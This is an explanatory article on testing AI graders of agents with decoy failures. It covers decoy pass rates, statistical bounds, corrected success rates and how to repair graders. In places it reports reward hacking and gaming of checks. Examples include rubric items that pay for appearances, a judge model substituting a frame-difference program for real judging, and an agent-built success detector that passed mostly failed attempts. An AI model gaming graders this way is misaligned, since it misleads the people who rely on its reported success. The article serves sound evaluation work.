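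The positive controls should include work by agents as well as tidy demonstrations by people. MiniWeb's graders were almost perfect on recordings of people but less reliable on work by agents. Pham-Dinh and colleagues had someone review 120 agent episodes to check the graders' verdicts. When the results were weighted to represent all the episodes, the AI judge was right about 92% of the time and the grading programs about 89%.

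Most of the estimated errors were rejections of real successes. The reviewer agreed with all 30 of the passes they checked where both graders had passed the episode. Episodes that both graders had failed were by far the largest group, and the reviewer thought the agent had succeeded in 3 of the 30 they checked. The estimate is rough because it rests on few episodes, but it suggests that agents had found ways to succeed that the graders didn't recognise.

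The review also found eight tasks with a faulty check or an unnecessary step. One check passed an agent that joined a meeting without entering the passcode. A decoy that skipped only the passcode would have exposed this fault, though near misses made by stopping a recording early might not have.

### Repeating the test

A language model can give different verdicts on the same output. Navasardyan and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash twice on the 30 scripted kitchen failures. It recognised 12 with the recommended settings and 17 with settings chosen to make its replies as repeatable as possible. Its average across the other collections was almost identical in the two runs, so a small set of decoys can give an unstable result even when a grader's overall performance is steady.

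A grader's accuracy can vary between runs even when its randomness is set to zero. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* used this setting to run one judging method three times with each of five models on the same 100 recordings. The standard deviation in accuracy between runs was up to 4 percentage points, depending on the model.

The tester should report how often the grader passes each decoy, for example two times in five, instead of taking a majority vote, which would hide this rate. If the real system grades each output only once, the rate is the best available estimate of the chance that such an output will pass. Five runs on each of 28 outputs (twelve decoys, twelve matched successes and four null submissions) require 140 verdicts, which most AI graders could produce within a few hours.

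Running a grader five times on one decoy gives a better estimate of how it treats that decoy, but little evidence of how it would treat one with a different defect, so it isn't a substitute for testing five decoys.

Order matters mainly for graders that compare two outputs, because AI judges often favour the output in a particular position. The tester should therefore submit the empty pen and its matched success, the pen with cows, in both orders. A judge that prefers the pen with cows in one order and the empty pen in the other hasn't identified the better pen, but it would appear to have caught the decoy if the tester had used only the first of those orders.

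Order can also affect a grader that scores several outputs in one conversation, since it can still see its earlier verdicts. The best solution is to start a new conversation for each output, as Yang and Wang did with their problems. If the real system grades in batches, the tester should do the same and shuffle each batch.

### Where AI graders go wrong on real failures

No known published study has given the empty pen or the unseen waterfall to a vision-language model. The closest evidence comes from AI graders watching robots and phone agents, where most of the failures happened naturally.

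In *FailBench*, about three-quarters of the failures weren't staged. The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, so it was wrong roughly one time in four. The strongest graders scored 0.90 or more on one collection of everyday tasks, but none scored above 0.60 on a collection of assembly tasks, where success often depends on whether two small parts have really joined.

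Navasardyan and colleagues think the graders do well when they can judge the outcome by seeing which object moved, and badly when they must tell whether the gripper or a part made contact. They base this on looking through examples, not on a count. If they are right, a vision-language model might detect an empty pen more reliably than a gap in a fence, because the gap may occupy only a few pixels.

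They also read the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-it, another Google model, on attempts it had misjudged. In one, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl stays empty for the rest of the video. The model wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl. The model also passed an attempt in which a gripper reaches for some grapes. In one of the three camera views it was given, the grapes seem to be in the gripper, but the other two show them on the table.

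The model's output often raised the right question but left it unanswered. In one case, the question was whether a toy was inside a drawer or just at its opening, and the model passed the attempt without resolving it. Navasardyan and colleagues describe a general tendency to treat attempts as successful unless something proves otherwise. They caution that they examined only a small share of the errors, mostly from one model, and that their evidence for this pattern isn't statistical.

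*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* examined recordings of phone agents that at least four of five judging methods graded incorrectly. With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the judges' underlying model, there were 48 such recordings, 18 of which were failures that the judges passed. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, there were 78, and 71 of them were failures that the judges passed.

The most common reason for GPT-5-mini's false passes was "surface UI match", the study's term for accepting a screen because it resembles the right one. This accounted for 8 of its 18 false passes and 17 of Qwen's 71, although Qwen more often overlooked a condition in the task or accepted half-finished work.

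Seventeen of the failures fooled most of the judging methods with both models. Recordings like these would make good starting points for decoys because their difficulty doesn't depend on one prompt or one company's model.

Failures that nearly succeed may also be more common than people expect. In *ARE-bench*, the best agent missed at least one requirement in 76 runs. In 47 of those, it missed only one or two, on checklists that averaged nearly 16 items. The other six agents showed a similar pattern.

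Two attempts at one task show how convincing such work can be. A researcher's program for matching photographs to three-dimensional scenes had stopped learning properly, and the agent had to repair it without departing from the method in a published paper. One attempt included a component named after the paper's technique, KPConv, but it was much simpler and treated each point separately. In the other, the agent got training working again and met 16 of the 20 checklist items, but the program departed from the paper's method in four places. A grader that checked only whether training had resumed would have passed the second attempt.

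False passes matter more when developers use the grader to train agents. In the phone study, researchers trained the same small agent four times, each time with a different grader supplying the rewards. When trained with the task's built-in checking program, the agent succeeded on 54.6% of the easier tasks. When trained with each of three AI graders, it succeeded on between 39.9% and 45.4%. The comparison favours the checking program, because the researchers also used it to measure the final results.

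Two of the AI graders, GPT-5.2 and Qwen, were equally accurate overall but made different kinds of mistakes. When GPT-5.2 passed an attempt, it was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for Qwen. The agent trained on GPT-5.2's verdicts peaked slightly higher, at 42.6% against 39.9% for the agent trained on Qwen's. But the two agents did equally well on the full set of tasks at the end of training, so the researchers treat the difference as only suggestive.

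## Turning verdicts into numbers

A decoy test produces a list of passes and fails. The tester uses it to calculate the decoy acceptance rate, D, which is the share of decoys the grader passes, and the success acceptance rate, S, which is the share of positive controls it passes. If an automated grader judges each output several times, the tester calculates the share of passes for each output, then averages those shares across the decoys to get D and across the positive controls to get S. A decoy that passes two times in five therefore counts as 0.4 of a pass.

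Neither rate means much alone, since a grader can get a D of 0 by failing everything or an S of 1 by passing everything. Subtracting D from S exposes both problems, because the difference is 1 for a perfect grader but 0 for one that always gives the same verdict or guesses at random.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same kind of difference for choosing an AI judge, calculated from failures in general instead of decoys. This difference, known as Youden's J, ranks judges in the same order as balanced accuracy. Plain accuracy depends on how many successes the test contains, so using it to choose a judge can lead to misleading pass rates. The tester should still report S and D separately. A grader with an S of 95% and a D of 25% has the same difference as one with an S of 75% and a D of 5%, but the first passes too many decoys and the second rejects too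 many successes.

A judge can avoid one kind of error and still often make the other. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave AI judges two pairs of answers for each of 102 tasks. The answers in one pair were identical, and in the other pair either the first or the second was better. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B never preferred one of two identical answers, whether its instructions were neutral or strict. But it picked the better answer 82% of the time with the neutral instructions and only 59% with the strict ones, mostly because it declared many more ties.

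### A 96% score that proved little

A high score can also come from an unbalanced test. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) measured how often language models invent references. A program looked up each citation in databases, and an AI judge with web access examined those the program couldn't confirm. In a first check, this pipeline agreed with Naboulsi's own labels on 96% of 50 citations.

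But 88% of those citations were real, so a judge that answered "real" every time would have scored 88%. The pipeline's score differed from that by four citations, and two equally good methods would differ by that much about one time in eight. Naboulsi concluded that the check couldn't distinguish the pipeline from a judge that always answers "real".

A second check used 150 citations, 73 of them fabricated. The pipeline identified 57 of the fabrications but misjudged 21 of the 77 real citations. When the results are weighted to reflect the full collection, its accuracy was 72%, compared with 55% for always answering "real". That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

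The lower score is therefore better evidence that the pipeline works. It doesn't mean the pipeline got worse, because the second set came from different models and included more fabrications by design. Only Naboulsi labelled the citations, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed.

### How many decoys are enough

A grader that rejects all 20 decoys in a test has a D of 0 for that test, but it might still pass other decoys of the same kind. If it passed 10% of such decoys in the long run, it would reject all 20 in a test about one time in eight.

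In general, a grader that passes a share D of decoys will reject n of them in a row with probability (1 − D)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of D at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is a one-sided 95% bound, meaning the method gives a bound at or above the true rate in at least 95% of tests. With 20 or more decoys, dividing 3 by the number of decoys gives nearly the same answer.

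| Decoys, all rejected | Upper bound on D |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39.3% |
| 12 | 22.1% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A grader that rejects all twelve BASALT decoys could therefore still have a D of 22%. Naboulsi's first check contained only six fabrications, so a pipeline that caught all six might still miss more than a third of fabrications in the long run.

The upper bound rises quickly once the grader passes a few decoys. Usami and colleagues required it to be at most 5%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b preferred one of two identical answers in 2 of 102 tasks, an observed rate of 2%, but its upper bound was 6%, so it didn't meet the requirement. Its true rate could still be 5% or lower, since 102 tasks were too few to rule out a higher one.

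The pass rate on positive controls, S, also needs a bound. If the grader passes all 20 controls, the matching lower bound on S is 0.05^(1/20), or 86.1%. A test with 59 decoys and only three positive controls measures the pass rate on decoys fairly well but provides very little information about S.

These bounds apply only to decoys like the ones in the test, because they assume a random sample and decoys aren't drawn at random from all possible failures. They depend on a simplified model and don't guarantee an error rate in real use, as Usami and colleagues say of their own bounds.

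### Decoys that resemble each other

A tester could make 59 decoys in an afternoon by building the same empty pen out of different kinds of wood. A grader would probably pass or reject them all, depending on whether it looks for animals. The 59 verdicts would then provide little more evidence than one, and the 5% bound would be far too optimistic.

Most sets are less extreme. Suppose 60 decoys come in 12 groups of five variants, and verdicts within a group have a correlation of 0.5. A standard adjustment from survey statistics divides the 60 by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so the set is equivalent to about 20 independent decoys and the upper bound rises from 4.9% to 13.9%. The tester rarely knows the correlation, so the cautious choice is to use the number of groups, 12, which gives an upper bound of 22.1%.

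Ignoring such groups can also create false differences between agents. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated eight equally good systems on 400 programming tasks, ten from each of 40 software projects. They wrongly found at least one system better than another 18.8% of the time when they treated the tasks as independent, but only 3.5% of the time when they treated each project as a unit.

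*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to do this. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, and each scientific paper supplied many pairs. To calculate the margin of error, the analysis repeatedly drew whole papers at random, instead of single pairs, and recalculated the result each time. A tester can draw whole groups of decoys in the same way. This doesn't work if the grader rejected every decoy, because every draw will then give a D of 0. In that case, the formula with the number of groups is better.

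Even a correct overall rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a grader passes 10 of 50 decoys, which are split evenly among five defects. It might be somewhat careless and pass two decoys with each defect, or it might catch every defect except theft and pass all ten pens with stolen cows.

Usami and colleagues found a similar gap in a larger test of 485 tasks. A Qwen3.5 judge with strict instructions matched the benchmark's choice of the better answer in 80% of comparisons, which met the study's standard. But it matched in only 38% of comparisons on tasks about following precise instructions.

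The tester should therefore report results for each target defect, with the number of decoys beside each rate. Reporting "0 of 3" is more honest than reporting "0%", because the upper bound for three decoys is 63%.

### Estimating how often the agent succeeds

People usually run a grader to find out how often an agent succeeds. The share of outputs that the grader passes, q, mixes two groups. Some are real successes, which the grader passes at the rate S. The others are real failures that got through, and F is the pass rate among the agent's real failures. If T is the agent's true success rate, then:

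q = T × S + (1 − T) × F

Multiplying out gives q = F + T × (S − F). Subtracting F and dividing by S − F gives the true rate:

T = (q − F) / (S − F)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is using results from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges in the same steps. The correction requires S to be larger than F, since otherwise the grader's passes carry no useful information about success.

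*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw pass rate overstates the success rate of weak agents and understates that of strong ones. If a grader passes 95% of successful outputs (S) and 25% of unsuccessful ones (F), the raw pass rate is too high when the true success rate is below 83% and too low when it is above. Above 83%, the grader wrongly rejects more outputs than it wrongly passes.

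D can replace F only if the grader passes the agent's real failures as often as it passes the decoys. In practice, all the failures would have to resemble the decoys, but real agents also fail in obvious ways, such as wandering off without building anything.

Suppose a grader passes 40% of an agent's animal pens. Its S is 95%, its D is 25%, and it passes only 2% of obvious failures. If a fifth of the agent's failures are decoy-like, F is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 6.6%, and the corrected success rate is 0.334 / 0.884, or 38%. The answer depends heavily on that share:

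| Share of failures that are decoy-like | F | Corrected success rate | Share of passes that are real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 41% | 97% |
| A fifth | 6.6% | 38% | 90% |
| Half | 13.5% | 33% | 77% |
| All | 25% | 21% | 51% |

The last column is for someone who relies on a single pass. With the same grader and the same pass rate, a pen that passes could be almost certain to be good or only slightly more likely to be good than bad.

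If nobody knows how the agent fails, the tester can report the whole range, from 21% to 41%. To narrow it, someone has to check a random sample of the agent's outputs for real failures. The tester can then estimate F directly by counting how many of those failures the grader passed.

A negative corrected rate means that the grader passes the agent's outputs less often than F, the rate at which it is assumed to pass failures. This can happen by chance in a small sample, but it usually means that F is too high.

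The rates also have to describe the same kind of verdict. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines AI judges that monitor customer transactions, found that a judge caught about one in five types of fault, but the rate it corrected was for single turns in a conversation. The paper therefore treats its corrected figures as rough illustrations. For the animal pen, a tester shouldn't use D from the form's question about animals to correct overall passes.

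*Catching One in Five* also warns against trusting a judge that reports no faults. If the judge misses most faults, a reported fault rate of 0% provides almost no evidence about the true rate, and only independent checks by people can supply that evidence.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The correction replaces a biased number with a less certain one, because S and F are estimates too. Lee and colleagues give a margin of error that accounts for all three. The variance of the corrected rate, which is the square of its standard error, is approximately:

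[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − T)² × F(1 − F)/m₀ + T² × S(1 − S)/m₁] / (S − F)²

Here n is the number of outputs the grader scored, m₀ is the number of known failures used to estimate F, and m₁ is the number of known successes used to estimate S.

Suppose all the failures are decoy-like. If the grader scored 200 pens and the tester had 40 known failures and 40 known successes, the corrected rate is 21%, plus or minus 18 percentage points. Scoring a million more pens would reduce the margin only to about 15 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from F. Using 160 known failures instead of 40 would reduce it to about 12 points without scoring any more pens.

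The failures matter more here because this agent mostly fails, but the successes would matter more for an agent that nearly always succeeds. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first, then using the results to decide how to split the remaining labelling between failures and successes.

A weak grader's results are hard to correct because the formula divides by S − F, which multiplies every error by about 1.4 when the difference is 0.70 and by 10 when it is 0.10.

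*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the agent's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together when human labels are scarce. The method restricts each of the judge's error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. This adds a small bias but makes the estimates steadier. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike.

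A second version groups the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group. This lowered the average squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best rival method, with the largest gains when there were few human labels. A single F can average two very different rates, so grouping helps for much the same reason that a tester should separate decoy-like failures from obvious ones.

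### How a ranking can flip

The correction matters most when two agents fail in different ways. Suppose a grader has an S of 95% and a D of 50%, and passes 2% of obvious failures. Agent A succeeds more often than Agent B, and its failures are obvious. Agent B often builds a tidy fence with no animals inside.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 40% | 20% |
| Decoy-like failures | 0% | 60% |
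| Obvious failures | 60% | 20% |
| Passes that come from successes | 38% | 19% |
| Passes that come from failures | 1% | 30% |
| Observed pass rate | 39% | 49% |

The grader gives agent B a score ten points higher than agent A's, although B succeeds half as often. The grader's F is 2% for agent A and 38% for agent B. Correcting each agent's score with its own F recovers the true success rates of 40% for A and 20% for B.

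Using one F for both agents can't fix the ranking. As long as S is larger than F, the formula gives the agent with the higher pass rate the higher corrected rate. It also widens the gap between the agents. With an F of 23%, the average over both agents' failures, the corrected rates are 23% for agent A and 37% for agent B, so the wrong agent now leads by 14 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case with real models in which correcting an AI judge's verdicts made a comparison less accurate but seemingly more decisive. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval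 from 19 to 49 points.

Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, was too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends measuring S − F separately for each model before sharing a correction between them. If the values clearly differ, the tester should make a weaker claim instead of looking for a formula that gives a better answer.

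S can also vary between agents. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three AI judges that graded agents on websites. The judges passed 84% to 88% of the real successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that succeeds in long runs would therefore score worse than an equally good one that succeeds in short runs, although run length may not be the cause of the lower pass rates.

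Grading errors don't always change a ranking. *KnowVis* (2026) corrected an AI judge's mistakes in an audit of five image generators, and no model moved by more than one place. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) flipped its judge's labels at random 1,000 times, at realistic error rates, and the order of the models barely changed. But random errors affect every model in much the same way, and *XL-SafetyBench* acknowledges that its simulation doesn't rule out systematic bias, the kind of error that favours agent B.

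The most dependable solution is to have people check a random sample of each agent's outputs. Suppose agents A and B each build 1,000 pens, and someone checks 100 of each. For agent B, they would find about 30 wrong passes and one wrong rejection, so the grader's 49% pass rate is about 29 points too high, and the corrected rate is 20%. For agent A, they would find about one wrong pass and two wrong rejections, so the grader's 39% pass rate is about one point too low, and the corrected rate is 40%.

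This method requires a random sample and correct human verdicts, but it doesn't need S, F or any assumption about what the failures look like. With 100 checks, agent B's rate would still be uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.

Ameur and colleagues tested a more elaborate version on partly simulated data for four agents. A single correction, even with the judge's exact average error rates, was off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked the four correctly in 250 attempts. With random human checks, the average error for every agent was below 0.3 points.

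### Choosing a cut-off for the grader

Many automated graders give a score instead of a pass or fail, so someone has to choose a cut-off for passing. Raising the cut-off lowers both D and S, and the best choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

Suppose a lenient cut-off gives an S of 95% and an F of 25%, and a strict one gives an S of 80% and an F of 5%. The table shows the expected mistakes per 100 outputs for two agents.

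| Agent's true success rate | Cut-off | Wrong passes | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Lenient | 15 | 2 |
| 40% | Strict | 3 | 8 |
| 90% | Lenient | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | Strict | 0.5 | 18 |

For the weaker agent, the strict cut-off avoids 12 wrong passes but adds six wrong rejections, so it is the better choice if a wrong pass is more than half as bad as a wrong rejection. For the stronger agent, it avoids two wrong passes but adds 13.5 wrong rejections, so a wrong pass would have to be nearly seven times as bad. A cut-off that suits an early agent may therefore be too strict for a later one.

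In the Sunday-hours example, a wrong rejection makes the manager spend an hour checking, while a wrong pass could change the opening times of 28 shops based on a guess, so a strict cut-off makes sense. If a grader only sorts a few hundred videos for a person to watch afterwards, a lenient cut-off makes more sense, because the person can still catch a wrong pass but will never see a success that the grader rejected.

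The same reasoning applies to the highest D a tester should tolerate. Usami and colleagues set thresholds of 5% for false preferences between identical answers and 75% for choosing the better answer, but call them working rules. They suggest assigning separate penalties to wrong choices, ties and unreadable replies, then comparing the expected totals. Their treatment of ties also applies to graders that can answer "unsure". That answer should carry a small penalty if a person can take over and a large one if the system needs a decision at once.

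### Setting the bar for an agent

A developer may also want to know whether an agent is good enough to release. Suppose it must fail no more than 10% of the time, and the grader has an S of 95% and an F of 25%. The grader would pass 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 88% of the outputs from an agent exactly at that limit, so the observed pass rate needs to be at least 88%, not 90%.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this conversion, then raises the required pass rate to allow for uncertainty in the grader's error rates. The aim is to keep the chance of approving an agent that misses the standard to about 5% or less. With 500 graded outputs, 40 known failures and 40 known successes, the formula raises the required pass rate from 88% to about 94%. Even a flawless agent would have little margin, because this grader would pass only 95% of its outputs. With 400 known successes instead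 of 40, the required pass rate falls to about 91%.

The formula relies on approximations that can be inaccurate when there are very few known failures. Feng and colleagues suggest exact bounds for those cases, like the ones used above for decoys. They also estimate the grader's error rates from a random sample of the agent's own outputs, so decoys can replace the known failures only if the agent fails in the same ways the decoys do.

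Sometimes the grader isn't worth using for this purpose. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when its verdicts improve on the human labels alone. The grader in this example doesn't meet that condition for an agent that really fails 5% of the time, so the developer would have a better chance of correctly approving the agent by using only the human-labelled outputs. A grader with an S of 99% and an F of 5% would meet the condition.

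## Repairing a grader and testing it again

When a grader passes a decoy, the tester should find the cause before changing anything. Suppose an AI grader watches the empty pen and passes it. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the pen must have animals in it works if the grader lacked that requirement. It won't help if the grader can't make out the ground behind the fence, and it may not help if the grader detected that the pen was empty and passed it anyway.

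### Finding the cause

Two extra questions usually narrow down the cause. The tester shows the grader the same frames without the task and asks how many animals are inside the fence. If the answer is wrong, the grader can't see the defect in this evidence. In a separate conversation, without the video, the tester asks what a finished pen must have. If the answer doesn't mention animals, the grader doesn't know the requirement.

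A grader that answers both questions correctly could have caught the decoy. Either it never checked inside the pen, or it found the pen empty and passed the decoy anyway. The grader's saved reply often shows which happened. Its answer to the animal question can't show this, because asking that question prompts the grader to look inside the pen.

*D&A* (2026), a paper on using AI models to score robots from video, describes an extreme case of a grader not looking at what the video showed. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.3 to score each moment of a video of a robot "unfolding the shirt", although the robot was folding it. The model wrote a short program that measured how much each frame differed from the one before, so any robot that kept moving would have scored well.

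Navasardyan and colleagues found milder cases among their robot recordings. Graders passed attempts in which a bowl sat upside down throughout, and one counted a bolt as inserted after the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. Too little reasoning doesn't seem to cause these errors. Gemma-4-31B-it wrote an average of 1,868 characters of reasoning before its wrong answers and 1,464 before its right ones, though harder cases may produce longer reasoning.

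| What the tester finds | Likely cause | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The grader miscounts the animals | It can't see the defect | Better evidence, or a check of the saved game |
| It counts correctly but doesn't list animals as a requirement | It doesn't know the requirement | A fuller task description |
| It gets both right, but its reply never mentions the inside of the pen | It didn't look | A separate question for each requirement |
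| Its reply says the pen is empty, and its verdict is a pass | It saw the defect and passed the pen anyway | A fixed rule for turning answers into a verdict, or a second grader |

### Choosing a repair

A closer view may be enough to repair a grader that can't see the defect. Navasardyan and colleagues had a model that didn't know the outcome look at four frames of each recording and draw a box around the area that would show it. The grader then judged a version cropped to that box. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. On the scripted kitchen failures, the model recognised 15 of 30 with the crop, down from 17 without it. Cropping to the pen would likewise make the animals easier to count but could cut out the house that the pen has to stand beside.

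Sometimes a tester can repair a grader by removing evidence from its input. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written programs for robots and other machines, describes an experiment on clips in which a robot was losing progress. Adding a false report of progress to the log turned correct verdicts into wrong ones 10 to 35 percentage points more often than adding a neutral line. A one-line warning that the log might be wrong removed most of the effect. If a grader passes the empty pen because the agent reported two cows inside, the tester can add a similar warning or delete the agent's report.

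If a grader doesn't check the output properly, the tester can ask about each requirement separately. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends using a separate AI judge for each aspect of a task and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks enough evidence. A simple program then passes the pen only if every answer is favourable. This also fixes a grader that detects that the pen is empty but passes it anyway, because the model no longer makes the final decision. "Unknown" answers should go to a person, because if they counted as passes, an agent could succeed by keeping the inside of the pen out of view.

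Another option is to skip the video and have a program count the animals in the saved game, which the tester used to confirm the decoy's failure. Such programs also have faults. Li and colleagues cite an audit of seven robot benchmarks that found 22 bugs, including a check that accepted a bottle knocked off a table as a bottle placed in a bin. After the auditors made corrections, one method's score on a group of tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, moving it from last place to first. A program that counts animals should therefore be tested with its own decoys. For example, a program that searches the smallest rectangle around the fence would pass an L-shaped pen with both cows standing outside it, in the notch of the L.

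A second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. *ZeroGUI* (2025), a method for training agents that operate computers, queries the same model several times and rewards the agent only if most or all of the verdicts are passes. Suppose a grader passes 95% of successes and 25% of decoys, and the tester requires three passes in a row. If the verdicts were independent, 86% of successes and 1.6% of decoys would pass. But if the 25% consists of decoys that the grader passes every time, the decoy pass rate stays at 25%.

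Using different models is safer but still limited. Navasardyan and colleagues combined their three best graders by majority vote and scored 0.78, versus 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost. After they set aside two graders that called almost everything a failure, 59 recordings fooled all eleven that remained.

### What strictness costs

Making the instruction stricter is the easiest way to repair a grader, but it is also easy to overdo. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) measured both the repair and the overcorrection. The grader, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, watched a robot arm and rated it 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the robot learned from those ratings. Before training, another model proposed 100 successive rewrites of the grader's instruction. The method kept a rewrite only if it scored better on clips from a few successful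 demonstrations, usually three.

One simulated task was to put a can into the right container. The table shows the share of clips that the grader passed.

| | Original instruction | Tuned instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Task not yet complete | 26.1% | 0% |
| Task complete | 100% | 68.8% |

The gap between the two rates shrank from 73.9 points to 68.8, so the tuned grader was slightly worse by that measure, which treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. But Gumbsch and colleagues cared much more about false passes, because a robot learns to repeat whatever earns a reward. Their robots learned better with the tuned instructions. With the tuned instruction, a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot had a 20% higher success rate after about 100 attempts.

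Gumbsch and colleagues used a scoring formula that could easily lead the search to make a grader too strict. The formula added the share of failures rejected to one hundredth of the share of successes passed. A perfect grader would score 1.01, and a grader that rejected everything would score 1.00. The original instruction for the can scored about 0.75, so an instruction to reject everything would have looked like a great improvement. The search rarely recovered once it found such an instruction, so they ran ten searches for each task and kept the best result.

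Even the best tuned instruction could make the grader very strict. On a task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, tuning lowered the false pass rate from just 1.4% to zero, but the share of successes that passed fell from 33.3% to 6.7%. Tuning can also make a grader less strict. On a task with a stick and a box, the grader rejected everything under the original instruction, but under the tuned one it passed 41.3% of the successes and none of the failures.

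An evaluation that grades too strictly makes good agents look bad. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The grader had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and gave the model a less restrictive set of tools, the score rose to 95%.

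Strictness does even more harm when a grader can interrupt an agent in the middle of a task. Li and colleagues cite a study of robot monitors which calculated that, even if a monitor caught every failure instantly, unnecessary restarts would outweigh its benefits once its false-alarm rate exceeded 2% to 3%. A real monitor with a false-alarm rate of 7.25% did worse than never intervening.

Before the repair, the tester should therefore decide how large a drop in the success acceptance rate to tolerate, then rerun every positive control after it. Of these controls, the unusual successes matter most. A grader told to require "two animals clearly visible in a standard pen" would reject the empty pen, but it might also reject the L-shaped pen with two rabbits.

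### Rubric items that reward appearances

A new rubric item can have the same weakness it was meant to fix. In the Sunday-hours example, the grader should check that the analyst compared the 12 trial shops with the other 28. A tester in a hurry might write "The workbook has a sheet headed Comparison", because that is easy to verify. The decoy with typed numbers instead of formulas has such a sheet, so it passes.

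In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) call a rubric "hackable" if a response could easily earn full marks without doing what the task requires. One of their examples, a rubric for grading a recommendation, awards five points for at least ten advantages and five for at least ten drawbacks, whether or not any of them are relevant.

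To measure the effect of such faults, the researchers damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in eight ways, producing 720 faulty versions. For the hackable versions, a language model replaced some items with checks for keywords, headings, length or number of entries. Five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.5, then voted on whether each item was essential to the task. An item's score ranges from −1, if none of the five considers it essential, to 1, if all of them do.

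Average scores fell more for the hackable rubrics than for any other kind. With half the items replaced, the effect size was a very large 2.83, and a panel of three other models gave a similar 2.51. A tester could use the same vote to review a new rubric before any grader uses it. But Aich and colleagues didn't grade any responses with the damaged rubrics, so the result doesn't show how many more decoys would pass.

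They also trained a simple classifier to identify the type of damage from changes in 17 measurements, and it was right 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 56.7% of the time when asked to read each rubric and name the fault. The classifier had an advantage, because its measurements included the difference from the undamaged rubric, which the model was not given. Still, the model identified only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, so asking an AI model whether a rubric has a problem is not a reliable check.

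Good items can also have the wrong weights. Aich and colleagues could assess the weighting in 48 of the original rubrics, and 10 of those tended to give more points to the less essential items. For example, a rubric for a decision memo might award five points each for the filename, one figure and clear headings, but only one point for the right recommendation. A memo with the wrong recommendation could still earn 15 of the 16 points. Making the essential items compulsory prevents this.

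### Testing on unseen decoys

A repaired grader will usually reject the decoy that prompted the repair, so that rejection is weak evidence of general improvement. Gumbsch and colleagues measured their false pass rate of zero on the same clips that guided the tuning. Every failure among those clips was an unfinished version of a success.

The tuned instructions show what this can miss. The original instruction required the can to be in its "corresponding container", one of four. The tuned version requires only that the can is in "a compartment of the container" and that the robot has let go. A can in the wrong compartment would satisfy it, but a successful demonstration doesn't contain that mistake.

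Other tuned instructions depend on quirks of the pictures. The one for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot near the spout, which the original task never mentioned. One version for closing a box with its lid doesn't mention the lid and passes the robot if the gripper has lifted the box and a green dot is visible on top. Robots trained with different tuned versions reached similar success rates, so these quirks did little harm in that simulator, but Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the instructions could fail if the visual conditions changed.

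Training a grader on known failures carries the same risk. Navasardyan and colleagues compared five models trained to detect robot failures with the general models their developers had started from. All five scored lower than the originals. One of them, Guardian, almost tied, at 0.627 against 0.629, because it scored higher on two collections made by its own developers. Without those two, Guardian scored 0.596 and the original scored 0.639.

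Li and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an AI agent had to build its own success detector for simulated robot tasks. The agent adjusted the detector using 16 attempts. The detector later marked 699 attempts as successful, but 91% of those had failed.

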